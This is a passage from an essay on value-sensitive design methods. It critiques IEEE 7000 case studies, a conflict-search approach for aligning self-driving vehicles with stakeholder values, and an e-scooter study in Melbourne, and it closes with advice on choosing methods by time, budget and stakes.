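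The start-up's business plan had contained 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and flexibility. The representatives noticed that doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest, and that patients might lie to get a sick note. They also saw that the service could protect privacy as well as threaten it, because shy patients could discuss a delicate problem from home.

A specialist then has to interpret several hundred such remarks. In this case, the researchers identified the core values by counting how often each came up, although they warn that a rarely mentioned value can be more essential. They recommend that the specialist use judgement and then ask the representatives whether the result is right. The specialist still has much power over what the company thinks its stakeholders said.

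Designers consult documents late in this process, to check and add to what people have told them. When people talked about privacy, they mentioned control over health data, security and staying anonymous. European data protection law adds rights that few patients would think of, such as being able to take their data to another provider. If designers bring in the law after the conversations, its vocabulary doesn't shape what people say. But a company that waits until then may spend weeks discussing an illegal feature.

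The ranking had the largest effect on the product. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the start-up to put knowledge first and become a platform on which doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses. The platform would have had to store and share patient data very securely. The chief executive instead put equality first and chose a help desk that refers any patient to a good specialist and stores as little data as possible. One person thus chose between two different companies that could have been based on the same 14 values. To limit this power, the method calls for executives to endorse their priorities publicly and recommends that they obtain the representatives' consent.

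For each requirement, the team then considers what could prevent the system from meeting it, and adds a safeguard. Most requirements need only a light analysis. If a failure would break the law or is reasonably likely to harm someone's life or health, the team has to assess each threat in detail and document its response. Before launch, the company should be willing to abandon the product on ethical grounds. After launch, it collects feedback and can reopen the list of values.

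There is little evidence that the process works. Spiekermann and Winkler tested it in four case studies of their own. The telemedicine start-up appears to be the one the students in Vienna analysed. If those students were its stakeholder representatives, real patients and doctors had little say. In 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use the method to improve its online portal for residents, but the announcement doesn't show what changed for users. A convincing test would have teams work on similar projects with and without the standard, then ask the people affected to judge the products a year later.

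Companies may also be reluctant to abandon products. Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, asked the students whether they would invest in the products they had just criticised. The students were generally optimistic and largely ignored the objections they had written down. Executives whose salaries depend on the product may ignore objections even more readily. As with the fusion plant, it would help to decide beforehand which findings should stop the project.

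### Starting from assumptions

Some teams treat their first list as a guess that they expect to be wrong. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose this for self-driving vehicles:

1. Developers assume a rough, cautious set of values for the people involved.
2. They build a simple model in which the vehicle and each person have goals, beliefs and possible actions.
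3. A computer searches the model for conflicts, meaning situations in which no action clearly serves the goals best, given what the vehicle believes.
4. Developers show these situations to stakeholders, for example as animations.
5. They revise the values and the model, and repeat the search until people recognise their own concerns in it.

In one example, a car overtakes a cyclist at a legal distance and still intimidates her. The developers start with a car that gives little weight to the cyclist's comfort, so that the computer will find many such moments. They then show cyclists the scene with different lighting and road surfaces. A cyclist who would have said "safety" in an interview might mention the noise or being splashed.

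The proposal answers much of Le Dantec and colleagues' objection, because the assumptions serve only to produce scenes that people can correct. However, the computer can find conflicts only between the parties in the model, so if nobody has modelled the family whose bedroom faces the road, no animation will show them lying awake. Rakow and colleagues would also let people report bad experiences once the vehicles are on the road. Developers could then compare each report with the vehicle's records, if the vehicle had recorded the relevant details. The cyclist is a worked example, so how well real cyclists would respond to the animations is still unknown.

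*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* reports a completed project on shared e-scooters in Melbourne, which began with documents and data. The researchers read academic studies, news articles, policy documents and accident reports to find out whom the scooters affected. They then analysed three months of trips to see where the scooters went. Trips tended to start and end within ten metres of a footpath. Fewer did so near a cycle lane, and only a small share began or ended near offices, businesses or public transport stops. The researchers therefore prioritised pedestrians and cyclists over shop owners and transport operators.

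They then interviewed six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and an employee of a scooter company. They asked about particular encounters, such as the last time a pedestrian had met a rider and how each had reacted. One rider described having to watch for cars when a cycle lane doubled as a parking space. Another remembered that scooters had annoyed her as a cyclist, before she started riding one. Researchers can use trip records to find where cyclists and scooter riders meet, but not to learn that they resent each other.

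Using data to decide whom to interview is better than asking whoever is available. But the trip data measure how often people come near a scooter, not how badly it affects them. A blind woman who stumbles over a parked scooter once a year may have more at stake than a cyclist who passes twenty a day. The guide tells designers to give priority to strongly affected groups as well as large ones, which would require studying the accident reports as closely as the map. The researchers also say they would have missed local businesses and nearby residents if they hadn't thought about shared space. They didn't test this with a second team working without that prompt, and ordinary brainstorming would probably have produced both groups.

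### Time, money, novelty and stakes

Winkler and Spiekermann sensibly advise teams that can't go back and forth between methods to reason first, then study people, and leave the technical work until last. A team with one week could spend a morning listing possible harms to each group, two days reading about similar products, and the rest of the week talking to five or six people. It should write its list before reading anything, because a good review article can narrow a team's thinking as much as a list of values can.

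A team's budget mainly limits stakeholder engagement, since conceptual analysis and document review require little beyond the team's time. A team with a small budget should spend it on hearing from the people whom documents represent worst. For a fall detector, that means night staff and residents with dementia before hospital managers, whose reports already convey their views. A team will usually learn more from five interviews with a neglected group than from another fifty survey answers from its customers.

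If the technology is familiar, documents are a good place to begin, because the team can learn from mistakes other people have already made. Many fall detectors already exist, for example, so a company making another should learn from documents, before its own trials, that residents take off ugly ones. With a new kind of technology, there is less to read and people have little experience to draw on. The team then has to rely more on reasoning at first, and should give people a prototype as soon as it has a safe one.

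When the stakes are high, a team should use all three methods and keep their results separate until the end, so that it can check them against each other. IEEE 7000's concern with life, health and the law is a reasonable test of high stakes, but the team should also consider how easily it could undo a mistake. A maker can change an alarm sound that residents dislike overnight with an update, but if it has built cameras into the walls of 300 bedrooms, finding out afterwards that relatives can't stop watching will cost far more than asking them beforehand would have.
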